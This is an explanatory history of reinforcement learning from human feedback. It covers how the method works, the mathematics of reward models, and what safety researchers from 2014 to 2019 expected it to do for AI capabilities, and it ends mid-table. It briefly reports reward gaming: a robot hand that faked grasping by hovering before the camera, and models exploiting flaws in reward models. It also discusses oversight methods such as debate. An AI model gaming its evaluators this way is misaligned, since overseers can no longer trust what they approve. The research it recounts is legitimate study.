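# What safety researchers expected human-feedback training to do for AI capabilities, 2017–2022

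## How human-feedback training works, and what a capability effect could mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or human-feedback training, trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one, a separate model learns to predict their picks, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the model predicts people will prefer. The idea of inferring people's goals from their choices comes from economics. The current form of RLHF became popular in 2017, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses. In 2017, the safety teams at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind presented it as a step towards safe AI.

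Five years later OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released on 30 November 2022. OpenAI now claims 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that figure on stage for ChatGPT itself, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). A method built for safety thus helped to make a mass product, and the question is whether the method's developers expected this.

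### From predicting text to following instructions

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) uses a backflip as an example of something that is easy to recognise but very hard to specify. A simulated robot began by moving at random, and every so often a person watched two short clips of it and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, taught the robot to flip. The team also spent two hours writing a scoring formula for a backflip by hand, but the resulting backflip was clumsier.

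Good writing is even harder to define with a formula, but most people can read two summaries of an article and say which they prefer. The procedure has more stages for language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Human-feedback training starts with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text, mostly from web pages. It has a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions. If a user asks it a question, it may well continue with three more, because questions on the web often come in lists. Ouyang and colleagues call the text-prediction objective "misaligned" because predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks.

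The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts. OpenAI then trained the base model further to imitate these answers, using a training set of roughly 13,000 prompts. This stage does not yet use a learned reward.

After the writing stage, the contractors rank several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, so a single sitting yields a lot of data. These comparisons, on about 33,000 prompts, train the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for answers the contractors would prefer.

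The last stage is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes answers to about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Using the reward model instead of contractors makes this stage affordable, because a reward model trained on human judgements for tens of thousands of prompts can score any number of new answers. The developer can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

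### The mathematics of a preference

Write r(A) and r(B) for the numbers that the reward model gives to two answers. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring A depends only on the difference between them:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the result, so a reward only has meaning in comparison with another.

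Training the reward model means making the choices that people actually made look probable. When the person chose A, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

If the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and the training step pushes the two rewards further apart. If the person chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the step pushes the rewards towards each other almost three times as hard. Over many thousands of comparisons, the rewards form a rough scale of what the contractors like.

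The reinforcement-learning stage could simply maximise this reward, but the reward model is only an approximation. Far from the answers on which it trained, it will give high scores to some text that no person would like, and a model under enough pressure will find that text. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. E[r(y)] is the average reward of π's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Casper and colleagues write the objective more generally, with a term for any such restraint, and give a divergence penalty as an example.

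The penalty does not correct flaws in the human judgements. OpenAI described one of the 2017 experiments, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the people watching approved. The team added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Casper and colleagues class failures that come from an evaluator's incomplete view as tractable. They class the broader problem, that people can be misled, as a fundamental limitation of the method, since the reward model is trained on approval whether or not it is deserved.

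The objective's exact theoretical solution helps show what human-feedback training can add to a model. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Suppose the starting model gives A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, with rewards of 2 and 1 as before. A rises to about 23% of answers with β at 1, and to about 86% with β at 0.25. So a good answer that the model already gave occasionally becomes the usual one. But a one-in-a-million answer with the same one-point advantage over everything else reaches only about one in 18,000 with β at 0.25. A much weaker penalty could in theory make even that answer nearly certain, but the algorithm can only reinforce answers that the model produces during training, and a one-in-a-million answer probably won't be among them.

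### Four ways to add to capabilities

A capability effect is any way the research made AI systems more able or more useful, or sped up their development. This definition is broad, so people who argue about whether human-feedback training "advanced capabilities" can easily be talking about different effects.

In the narrowest sense, a capability effect is a new ability, meaning that the trained model can do something that no amount of effort would have got the base model to do. Checking this would require trying the base model with many different prompts, worked examples inside the prompt and thousands of samples. If the base model succeeds occasionally, it already had the ability in some form. As the one-in-a-million case suggests, the distinction between new and existing abilities is a matter of degree.

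Human-feedback training can also produce a different kind of gain by making an existing ability easier to use. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could summarise computer code and answer questions about it, although such requests were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3, its base model, could do these tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting and usually did not follow a plain instruction. These findings come from qualitative trials, so there is no success rate. The difference may be small for a patient specialist, but someone who gives up after one useless answer would see a model that works where the old one did not.

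A third possibility is that the training makes the model a better product in ways that standard tests can miss. Among the customer prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data, 45.6% asked the model to generate text and 11.2% asked it to brainstorm. Only 3.5% asked for classification and 2.6% for answers to questions about a supplied text, though many academic benchmarks consist largely of such tasks. A model could therefore score lower on benchmarks and still please paying customers more.

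Finally, the work can attract investment or competition. A successful product brings in revenue to pay for computing power and staff, and rivals hurry to match its success. This could happen even if the product's underlying model had no new abilities. It also depends on the decisions of investors and competing companies, which a researcher comparing two training methods has little special knowledge about.

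The commercial effect is the part of the capability effect that consists of better products, revenue, investment and competition. A capability effect is dual-use when the original work was done for safety. Casper and colleagues describe human-feedback training as both a technique for studying alignment and a practical tool for systems already on the market.

The term "human feedback" is also ambiguous, because supervised fine-tuning depends on human labour too. OpenAI let customers try an early InstructGPT, trained only on example answers, before the full version existed. Someone who wrote that "human feedback" would make language models useful might have meant the example answers, the reward model or both, and how much of a later product's success to credit to human feedback depends on which they meant.

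### Alignment tax and replaceability

Safety researchers already had a term, the alignment tax, for the performance, money or time that a developer loses by making a system aligned. Ouyang and colleagues used it to describe how, after human-feedback training, their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They greatly reduced the drop by mixing in more training on the kind of text the base model had learned from.

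A tax can also be negative, meaning that the aligned system performs better than the unaligned one. The same model can have a positive tax on a translation benchmark but a negative one when judged by customer preference. Safety researchers wanted a low tax because companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that barely reduces performance. Anyone who expected a negative tax was predicting a capability effect, even if they didn't call it that.

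Replaceability is the extent to which others would have done the same work anyway, and how soon. If another group would have released an equivalent method eight months later, the original research mostly brought its effects forward by eight months. Estimates of replaceability are guesses, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, though some evidence bears on them. By 2021 other groups were fine-tuning language models, without a reward model, on large collections of standard tasks phrased as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues cite several such studies that found better performance on tasks outside the training set. So others would probably have developed some sort of instruction-following model anyway. This evidence doesn't settle whether such models would have been good enough for a mass-market product, and OpenAI's contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to the company's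 own versions of two of the existing ones.

Whether someone else would soon have developed human-feedback training matters a great deal for how much credit or blame researchers deserve, but much less for whether they foresaw its effects. A researcher could fully expect the training to improve products and go ahead anyway, believing that somebody else would do it within the year.

### What a forecast can get right

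A forecast about a capability effect can be right or wrong about its direction (more capability or less), its mechanism (how the effect comes about), its size and its timing. These come apart easily. Suppose a researcher had written this invented forecast in 2019:

> Training on human judgements will make language models more useful, because people will be able to ask for what they want in plain words. A few thousand specialists will benefit, probably in the late 2030s.

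The direction is correct. The mechanism is also correct if easier use was an important part of ChatGPT's appeal, though participants disputed the causes of its success soon after the release. The size is wrong by a factor in the hundreds of thousands, judging by the current number of users, and the timing is wrong by about fifteen years.

This researcher foresaw the effect in a sense, but predicted only its direction. That prediction follows almost directly from a description of the method, since training a model to produce outputs people prefer should make its outputs more useful to them. The forecast would not have alarmed someone deciding in 2019 whether to publish the method, because the effect's urgency depended on its size and timing. A forecast deserves more credit if it names a mechanism, and much more if it commits to a size or a date.

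### What counts as evidence of foresight

People who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. A contemporaneous statement, meaning a dated public text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, is therefore better evidence than a later recollection, even one from the person best placed to know. A memory of having worried about products needs the same caution as a memory that nobody thought of them.

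Recollections still have some value as evidence, because private conversations between colleagues survive only in memory unless somebody publishes the notes or emails. Ignoring them would leave out much of what happened inside the laboratories. But a claim about a private conversation in 2019 that first appears in 2023 is evidence from 2023 about 2019.

The lack of a published prediction does not prove that nobody foresaw the commercial use. A researcher may have thought it too obvious to mention, or avoided writing about it so as not to encourage it. The omission is stronger evidence that an author didn't foresee products if the author set out to list the method's likely effects and left them out, though the list includes only what the author chose to publish.

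## 2014–2017: human feedback proposed as a way to make AI safer and easier to use

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that popularised human-feedback training, began writing in 2014 about how to get useful work out of capable machines. Copies of several of his early essays survive on Arbital, a website for explanatory writing. The essays are mainly about usefulness, which Christiano treated as part of the safety problem.

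### Usefulness as a safety goal

In his 2014 essay *The steering problem*, available on Arbital, Christiano supposed that AI researchers had already reproduced human abilities such as prediction and planning. He asked whether anyone could then write a program "as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities". His example was an AI that runs an academic conference. The organisers could try to define a good conference, but their requirements are too complicated to write down exactly. They could have the AI imitate successful organisers, but then it would never outperform them. Or they could tell it to maximise people's satisfaction, but it would optimise whatever they measured, and measuring satisfaction thoroughly would make the conference much more expensive.

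Christiano considered a program as useful as a person for some task only if any project that relied on the person could switch to the program without needing much more time, computing power or human labour. He set this strict standard because of competition. A million people can't closely supervise a billion machines, so work that needs no supervision would become steadily more efficient and, unless people coordinated to prevent it, would outcompete work that kept humans involved.

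He also expected this research to have commercial value eventually. He wrote that researchers had studied prediction before it was "commercially relevant", and that it might be sensible to do the same with steering. He listed the question of whether adequate incentives to solve the problem already existed and promised to discuss it, but he never returned to it in his replies to objections. Answering "yes" would have meant predicting that companies would develop such methods for profit. He said that AI probably wouldn't reproduce human abilities within the next few decades, though he warned against being confident about this.

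Christiano later dated his first writing on training from human evaluations to 2015. In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, he imagined a system that answers questions in ordinary language. The usual approach would be to train it on example answers written by people, but he saw several drawbacks. The system would get no credit for a good answer that differed from the human one, and it couldn't learn to outperform the people it copied. In a long conversation, it would also get questions unlike those in its training data.

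People could instead score the system's own answers, including its answers to questions from real users. To save labour, developers could train an "evaluator" to predict the scores and use it to train the question-answering system. Christiano thought comparisons might work better than absolute scores, because judges could become stricter as the system improved without rescaling their earlier scores. This design is close to the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The Arbital copy of the essay is undated, but the essay was almost certainly written before June 2017, because Christiano described the evaluator as something still to be made to work, and he and his colleagues had done that by then.

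He wanted cheaper feedback for two reasons, both related to safety research. It would make safety methods that rely heavily on human involvement more competitive, and it would let researchers start experiments they couldn't yet afford. He knew that mainstream AI researchers would want the same techniques and saw this as an advantage, since he hoped the topic would be a point of agreement between safety research and mainstream AI research. He didn't discuss whether a question-answering system trained this way would sell.

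### How much could safety cost?

In another undated essay on Arbital, Christiano described how a system could learn from an expensive human judgement without needing it very often. Suppose that every action earns a cheap automatic reward R, such as the money it makes, while A is the overseer's judgement of the same action. The system always receives R. On a small random fraction ε of actions, the overseer also gives a judgement, and the system receives an extra (A − R)/ε. Its average reward is then

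R + ε · (A − R)/ε = A

On average, the system trains on the overseer's judgement, even though the overseer sees few of its actions. If R is 5, A is 4 and the overseer checks 1% of actions, each checked action gets a correction of −100, which averages −1 across all actions. Rare, large corrections make training noisy, so the method works best when R is close to A. Christiano suggested replacing R with a learned model of the overseer's judgement, so that the corrections would shrink as the model improved.

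His target was an aligned system with almost no loss of efficiency, or an alignment tax near zero. He didn't suggest that the tax might be negative. He suspected that society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more than unaligned AI, or even twice as much, but he thought that aiming for zero would expose problems that researchers might otherwise ignore.

He was more pessimistic about systems that researchers could build at the time. In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, he proposed training a system to choose actions that a human operator would score highly, with the operator reviewing only a small fraction of them. The proposal would succeed if, for every task that developers could automate at a given cost, his system could do it in a way the operator liked without costing much more. But he expected a version built with existing technology to fall short of the state of the art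 in most areas. One of his two main worries was that the need for human understanding would significantly harm performance. Someone with this worry wouldn't expect the method to give AI companies a large boost soon.

In November 2016, Christiano argued that developers might build human-level AI from existing techniques, without any new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10%. If it was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. Developers could try to stay in control by limiting their systems, but any developer could then gain an economic advantage by removing the limits. A method that kept systems both competitive and obedient would reduce the incentive to remove them. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as valuable if powerful AI arrived within 15 years. He did not discuss the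 possibility that a working alignment method would itself shorten timelines.

In *AI alignment topics*, an undated description of research he wanted to fund, Christiano asked for "differential progress", meaning work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. This test only makes sense if alignment work can also advance AI in general, so he took that possibility seriously when he wrote it. It is unclear whether that was before the 2017 experiments.

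### Russell's commercial argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, said more explicitly that he expected companies to work on aligning machines with human values because customers would reject machines that lacked them. In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he imagined a domestic robot that cooks the cat because the children are hungry and the fridge is empty. He thought one or two such incidents would stop people from buying robots, so he foresaw "a values industry" with "a huge economic incentive to get it right".

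Russell favoured inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people's behaviour and works out what goals would explain it. A robot that sees its owner grind beans every morning and then look happy should learn that the owner values coffee. Unlike human-feedback training, this doesn't require anyone to compare the robot's own attempts at a task. The commercial argument applies to both techniques, because customers care about how a robot behaves rather than how it was trained.

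Russell repeated the argument in an undated essay on Edge. He listed "solid economic incentives" third among five reasons for optimism about value alignment, and predicted that moral philosophy would become "a key industry sector". *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), the slides for a January talk, extended the point to "subintelligent systems" such as photo-labelling software, where some mistakes are far worse than others. He suggested that researchers who found the control of very advanced AI too hard to study directly start with an intelligent personal assistant or a smart home.

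These statements predict a commercial benefit, on the grounds that customers need to trust a product before they will buy it, but they don't specify its size or date. Russell also used the prediction to reassure people, since the profit motive would help pay for safety research. But by the same reasoning, if nobody will buy a household robot until it shares their values, whoever solves that problem also opens the market for household robots, and the revenue can pay for more capable ones. Russell didn't draw this less reassuring conclusion in these statements.

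### The 2017 experiments

Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. That June he published the first large test of the method, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, with five co-authors, including Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind. The team used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each task normally comes with a programmed reward, such as the game score. The team hid this reward from the learning system and used it only to measure how well the system did.

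Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. Each choice took three to five seconds on average, and each task required between 30 minutes and five hours of human work. The reward model added up its rewards over each clip and used the difference between the totals to predict the contractor's choice, as in the formula for comparing two answers.

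The team adjusted that formula for human error by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. If the original formula gives a probability p that a person prefers clip A, the adjusted probability is

0.9p + 0.05

The prediction can therefore never go above 95%. Suppose the reward model scores A 10 points above B and a contractor clicks on B by mistake. The original loss would be about 10, but the adjusted loss is about 3, so the mistake affects the reward model much less.

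The team also trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons, and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This was supposed to make each question more informative, but on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

On the robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the programmed reward, but was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always preferred the higher-scoring clip, the system did slightly better than with the programmed reward. The team thought the learned reward gave earlier guidance, because it rewarded behaviour that usually leads to a high score later. Human comparisons were between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient on most tasks. They were clearly better than the program's on one task, Ant, where the contractors had instructions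 to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

Atari games were harder. The team collected 5,500 human comparisons per game, and the results were mostly similar to, or slightly worse than, those from the same number of automatic comparisons. On Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 automatic comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real score. On Space Invaders and Breakout, the system improved a lot with automatic comparisons but never matched training on the real score. With human comparisons, the system couldn't get past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, human comparisons worked better than training on the score. A car driven at random rarely overtakes another, so the score offers little to learn from at first, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

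The backflip was part of a third group of tests, on behaviours that had no programmed reward. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah also learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons, again in less than an hour. The Enduro system learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them after about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background confused it.

People had to keep giving feedback throughout training because a reward model that had learned only from early, clumsy play gave poor guidance once the system played differently. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, the Pong system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely.

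The evidence from human feedback is limited, despite the number of tasks. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, whereas the results for the alternatives are averages of three or five runs. The researchers gave all the feedback for the new behaviours themselves. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) nevertheless used the backflip as an example of what a non-expert could teach. The contractors' results support the claim that non-experts can teach a system to play games and control simple robots, but the experiments didn't test whether non-experts could teach it something new.

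### What the developers said the method was for

On the first page of their paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly on tasks with a clear reward, and that removing this restriction "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". Their examples of tasks without a clear reward were cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. In the next paragraph they turned to safety, arguing that communicating people's actual objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards addressing concerns about misalignment. They ended by calling the work a step towards practical applications of reinforcement learning to complex real-world tasks.

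Both companies' announcements put safety first, and OpenAI used its announcement to recruit for its safety team. But OpenAI also expected many goals to be quicker and more intuitive to specify through human feedback than by writing a formula. Leike and colleagues emphasised that people "with no technical experience" could teach the system by reviewing only about 0.1% of its behaviour. The paper's abstract gives a more cautious figure of less than 1%.

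In effect, the developers predicted that the method would make AI more useful, and they saw this as a benefit. In their technical paper and two announcements, they didn't discuss revenue, competition between laboratories or any danger in expanding what machine learning could do. This omission is weak evidence about what they privately expected, since such documents don't usually list a method's possible harms.

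The paper also contains some evidence on whether others would have developed the method anyway. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach that Riad Akrour and his collaborators had published in 2012 and 2014, and they saw their own contribution as making it work with modern neural networks and much more complex tasks. The idea was therefore already available to any laboratory willing to do the engineering.

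### Reception and doubts about cost

In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, the reporter doubted that the method would remain affordable, because a backflip takes a second to judge but cooking a meal or sending emails would need more human feedback. Amodei replied that people might give more information in less time by using language or by pointing to the part of the screen that showed good behaviour. He also acknowledged that the results so far covered only very simple environments.

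The same article lists driving, organising events, writing and providing tech support as possible uses. The wording leaves unclear whether the list came from Amodei or the reporter. Either way, the article connected the method with writing and tech support within days of the method's release, five years before ChatGPT. The list does not indicate how large these uses might become, or when.

People who followed AI safety had different complaints. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected to the neural networks' many unexplained settings and asked how much of this "black magic" was necessary. Amodei answered that the team had added human feedback to a standard reinforcement-learning system and changed very little else. None of the commenters asked whether the work might speed up AI development, although a safety method that is easy to add to existing systems is also easy for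 a company to adopt.

These criticisms all concerned the method itself: its cost, its dependence on the evaluator's judgement and its reliance on neural networks that nobody fully understood. Some of the developers had shared the practical doubts. Leike later wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that when he began the project he thought it reasonably likely that the method wouldn't really work. Defending the research in 2023, Christiano recalled that most machine-learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, and that many alignment researchers had agreed.

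Christiano's earlier writing partly supports this memory. In *Efficient feedback*, he called the expense of feedback a serious obstacle. The 2017 paper also says that using human feedback directly as a reward is "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Neither text records what other researchers thought.

A researcher who believed that human judgement was too expensive had good reason to expect human feedback to have little effect on capabilities. Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of feedback for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. If people had to watch a thousand hours of play instead, labour would cost about $7,200 at the same wage, almost 300 times the cost of the computing. At that price, the method would remain a laboratory demonstration and could hardly affect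 products or investment. The researcher could still accept that human feedback would make AI more useful if it were cheap.

The reward model cut the cost of labour for short clips to about that of computing, and the team concluded that further savings on feedback were already bringing diminishing returns. Longer tasks remained a problem. If judging an email took five minutes, 5,500 judgements would take about 460 hours and cost roughly $3,300 at the minimum wage. A company could easily afford that, but a harder task might also need far more comparisons, and there was no way to tell from the 2017 experiments. Christiano tried the method on a language model later that year, but the results weren't promising enough for him to scale it up.

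## 2018–2020: from games to language models

After the 2017 experiments, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind could train a system on human judgement as long as a person could recognise good behaviour in a two-second clip. They expected future AI to do work much harder to check, such as writing a research paper or running a business. Their main ideas for supervising that work relied on people and AI systems exchanging arguments, summaries and criticism, so they needed systems that could use language.

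### Why the safety teams wanted language

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Suppose a user asks where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know everything about both places, because each system has a reason to point out the other's most damaging mistake. The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

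Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. It builds directly on human-feedback training. To save judges' time, Irving and colleagues planned to train a reward model on some of the judges' verdicts and let it decide most debates.

They used an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, to show what debate might add. Let H be the judge's check. A judge who sees a question q and a proposed answer x, with no debate, can settle questions of the form

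there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1

where 1 means that the judge accepts the answer. With an opponent who can make one reply, y, this becomes

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

In a debate, an answer has to survive every possible objection. With enough rounds of objection and reply, an ideal debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games. A judge who can only check answers is limited to the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller. Irving and colleagues didn't expect real systems to reach the theoretical limit, but the analogy with complexity theory gave them hope that debate could solve alignment "without sacrificing model strength".

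"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) described debate in ordinary language as the eventual goal, but the team considered the dialogue systems of the time too weak for it and tested the idea on images of handwritten digits instead. A judge program that saw six randomly chosen pixels identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This was a mild test, because neither debater could lie about a pixel. The team would need much better language models to find out whether debate worked with human arguments, so its safety research gave it a reason to want AI capabilities to improve, at least in language.

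In November 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers proposed using AI systems trained on easy tasks to help people judge harder ones (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*). For example, someone judging an AI-written fantasy novel would normally have to read all of it, but AI assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People would train those assistants with human feedback too, since a summary is easier to judge than a novel.

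The DeepMind team gave several reasons to use language in training. People could give goals and feedback in words, which would be more efficient than clicking on clips. A reward model that represented tasks in language might work better in unfamiliar situations, and researchers might find it easier to interpret.

### What the two proposals said about economic value

Leike and colleagues discussed practical uses more openly than the 2017 announcements had. Their examples ranged from ordering food and answering emails to software engineering and running a business. They wrote that reinforcement learning could in principle represent "essentially all economically valuable tasks that can be done on a computer". A usable reward was one of the main things missing. They ended by suggesting that alignment research could be key to addressing bottlenecks in deploying machine learning before they arose.

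Leike and colleagues gave a reason to expect more deployment. If companies can't deploy AI because they can't specify what they want from it, a method for learning what people want will lead to more deployment. They didn't say when the increase would come or how large it would be, and they warned that their approach might fail. They presented the possible economic gain as a reason for optimism.

Irving and colleagues wrote less about practical value. In the first sentence of their abstract, they said that AI must learn complex human goals to become broadly useful for real-world tasks. They returned to usefulness later, when they considered whether anyone would adopt debate.

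### How the language project developed

Christiano wrote the main account of how OpenAI's project developed in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. He recalled that Alec Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017 that applied human feedback to an LSTM, an older type of language model. The prototype did not look worth scaling up. Christiano had planned to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of a more ambitious oversight method around the end of that year. He later judged both schedules too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

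Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017. Christiano recalled that Irving was more convinced than Christiano himself that language models were the most important place to study these methods, and that Irving wanted to start with human feedback and then move on to debate. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which finished its first project in 2019. The team had to build a lot of infrastructure for training and scaling language models, because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2, its 2019 language model.

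When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. He recalled that its next paper improved the method until it seemed ready for production, and that some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products under Ryan Lowe. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Leike, who had moved from DeepMind, took over.

The published papers confirm parts of this history. Irving and Radford are both listed as authors on the 2019 paper, and Christiano is listed as team lead on the 2020 paper. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he had worked on human feedback to make research on its deeper flaws possible, and to persuade others that those flaws were worth studying. The papers can't confirm his recollection of his motives, but the 2018 debate proposal supports it, since it treats learning from human preferences as a step towards supervising harder tasks.

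If Christiano's memory of the schedule is right, he expected something better to follow basic human feedback soon. He also recalled expecting debate and related methods to first give interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and being wrong by about two orders of magnitude in model size. A researcher who expected this had less reason to think about what the basic method would do over several years as a product in its own right.

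The safety team's infrastructure may have separately advanced capabilities, since tools for training large language models are useful with or without human feedback. Christiano's account doesn't establish how much of the team's work OpenAI reused elsewhere, or how soon others would have built the same tools.

### Why a safety method had to be competitive

Christiano had argued since 2014 that competition would drive out safety methods that made systems much more expensive or less capable, and both 2018 proposals relied on this argument.

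Leike and colleagues set three requirements for a solution, one of which was that it be "economical". An aligned system should cost no more to train and perform no worse than a system trained in other ways, so that nobody has an incentive to build an unaligned one. They doubted that training systems to imitate people would meet this requirement in the long run, because a perfect imitator is only as good as the person it copies.

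Irving and colleagues worried that debate, their own method, might produce weaker systems than other methods, because a system might need extra capacity to argue well on top of what it needed to know the answer. In that case, they wrote, debate would be "less likely to be used". They hoped that looking for counterarguments would turn out to be a good way to think anyway, so that the training would reduce performance little or not at all. They also thought developers might distrust answers that no system could explain, and might accept a slower method if the delay was not too long. The need for human input was a further disadvantage, because a rival could train in a simulated environment without any.

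This argument already implies a commercial benefit. Write U for what an ordinary system earns its developer, A for what the aligned version earns, and C for the extra cost of aligning it. A developer interested only in profit will align the system if

A − C > U

Developers have to pay people for their judgements, so human-feedback training increases profit only if the aligned product brings in enough extra revenue to cover that expense. If feedback costs $1 million a year, the aligned product has to bring in over $1 million a year more than the ordinary one. A profit-seeking company that adopts human-feedback training voluntarily therefore expects it to improve the product.

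Some developers also care about safety for its own sake, or fear regulators and bad publicity. If this is worth S to them, the condition becomes

A + S − C > U

A developer that cares enough about safety will accept a product that earns less. But safety researchers made the competitiveness argument because they didn't want to depend on every developer caring that much. Anyone who hoped that companies without much concern for safety would adopt human feedback was relying on it to be profitable.

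The formula doesn't determine the size of the benefit, and an extra $1 million a year would hardly affect the pace of AI development. But Leike and colleagues thought many real-world tasks lacked any usable reward, which is a reason to expect a larger benefit. For those tasks U might be close to zero, and a method that supplied the reward could open a whole market. Neither they nor Irving and colleagues discussed whether companies would spend the proceeds on more powerful AI.

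### MIRI chooses secrecy

By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that worked mainly on the theory of aligned AI, restricted publication because its work might be useful to AI developers. It announced in November 2018 that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless its staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

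Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave several reasons for not sharing its research widely. MIRI was in a hurry, and its researchers thought they would make faster progress if they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas or justify their intuitions to a wide audience. He doubted that outsiders would get much from those ideas. He also thought it reasonable to worry that a better theoretical understanding of AI could lead to advances in capabilities. MIRI's staff had found that they thought more freely when they could share an idea with colleagues first and wait to consider its dangers until they wanted to publish it.

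Concern about the dual-use effects of safety research was therefore public in the same month as DeepMind's proposal. MIRI's policy applied to its own research and wasn't a forecast about human feedback, and the worry about capabilities was only one of the reasons for it. But that worry applied at least as strongly to a method whose developers wanted companies to use it. Researchers who were counting on the method becoming standard practice across the industry had to publish it and accept that it would also help people with no interest in safety.

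### The 2019 experiments

Irving's team reported its first results in September 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019). The team used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The model had two kinds of task: continuing a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and summarising news articles or Reddit posts.

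Workers hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, chose the best of four outputs at a time, so that they only had to read the original text once. The formula for comparing two answers extends easily to four:

P(A chosen) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C) + e^r(D))

If the reward model gives the four answers rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, it predicts that a person will choose the first about 53% of the time. With only two answers, the calculation is the same as the earlier formula.

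The style tasks needed very little feedback, so a company could already use the method to get text in a particular tone cheaply. After 5,000 human choices, people preferred the trained model's cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86%. Using 20,000 choices made no clear difference. The team also trained a model to score well on an automatic classifier of positive product reviews, and people preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time.

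Summarising was harder, and the results looked better than they were. The table shows how often people preferred the model trained on 60,000 human choices to each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
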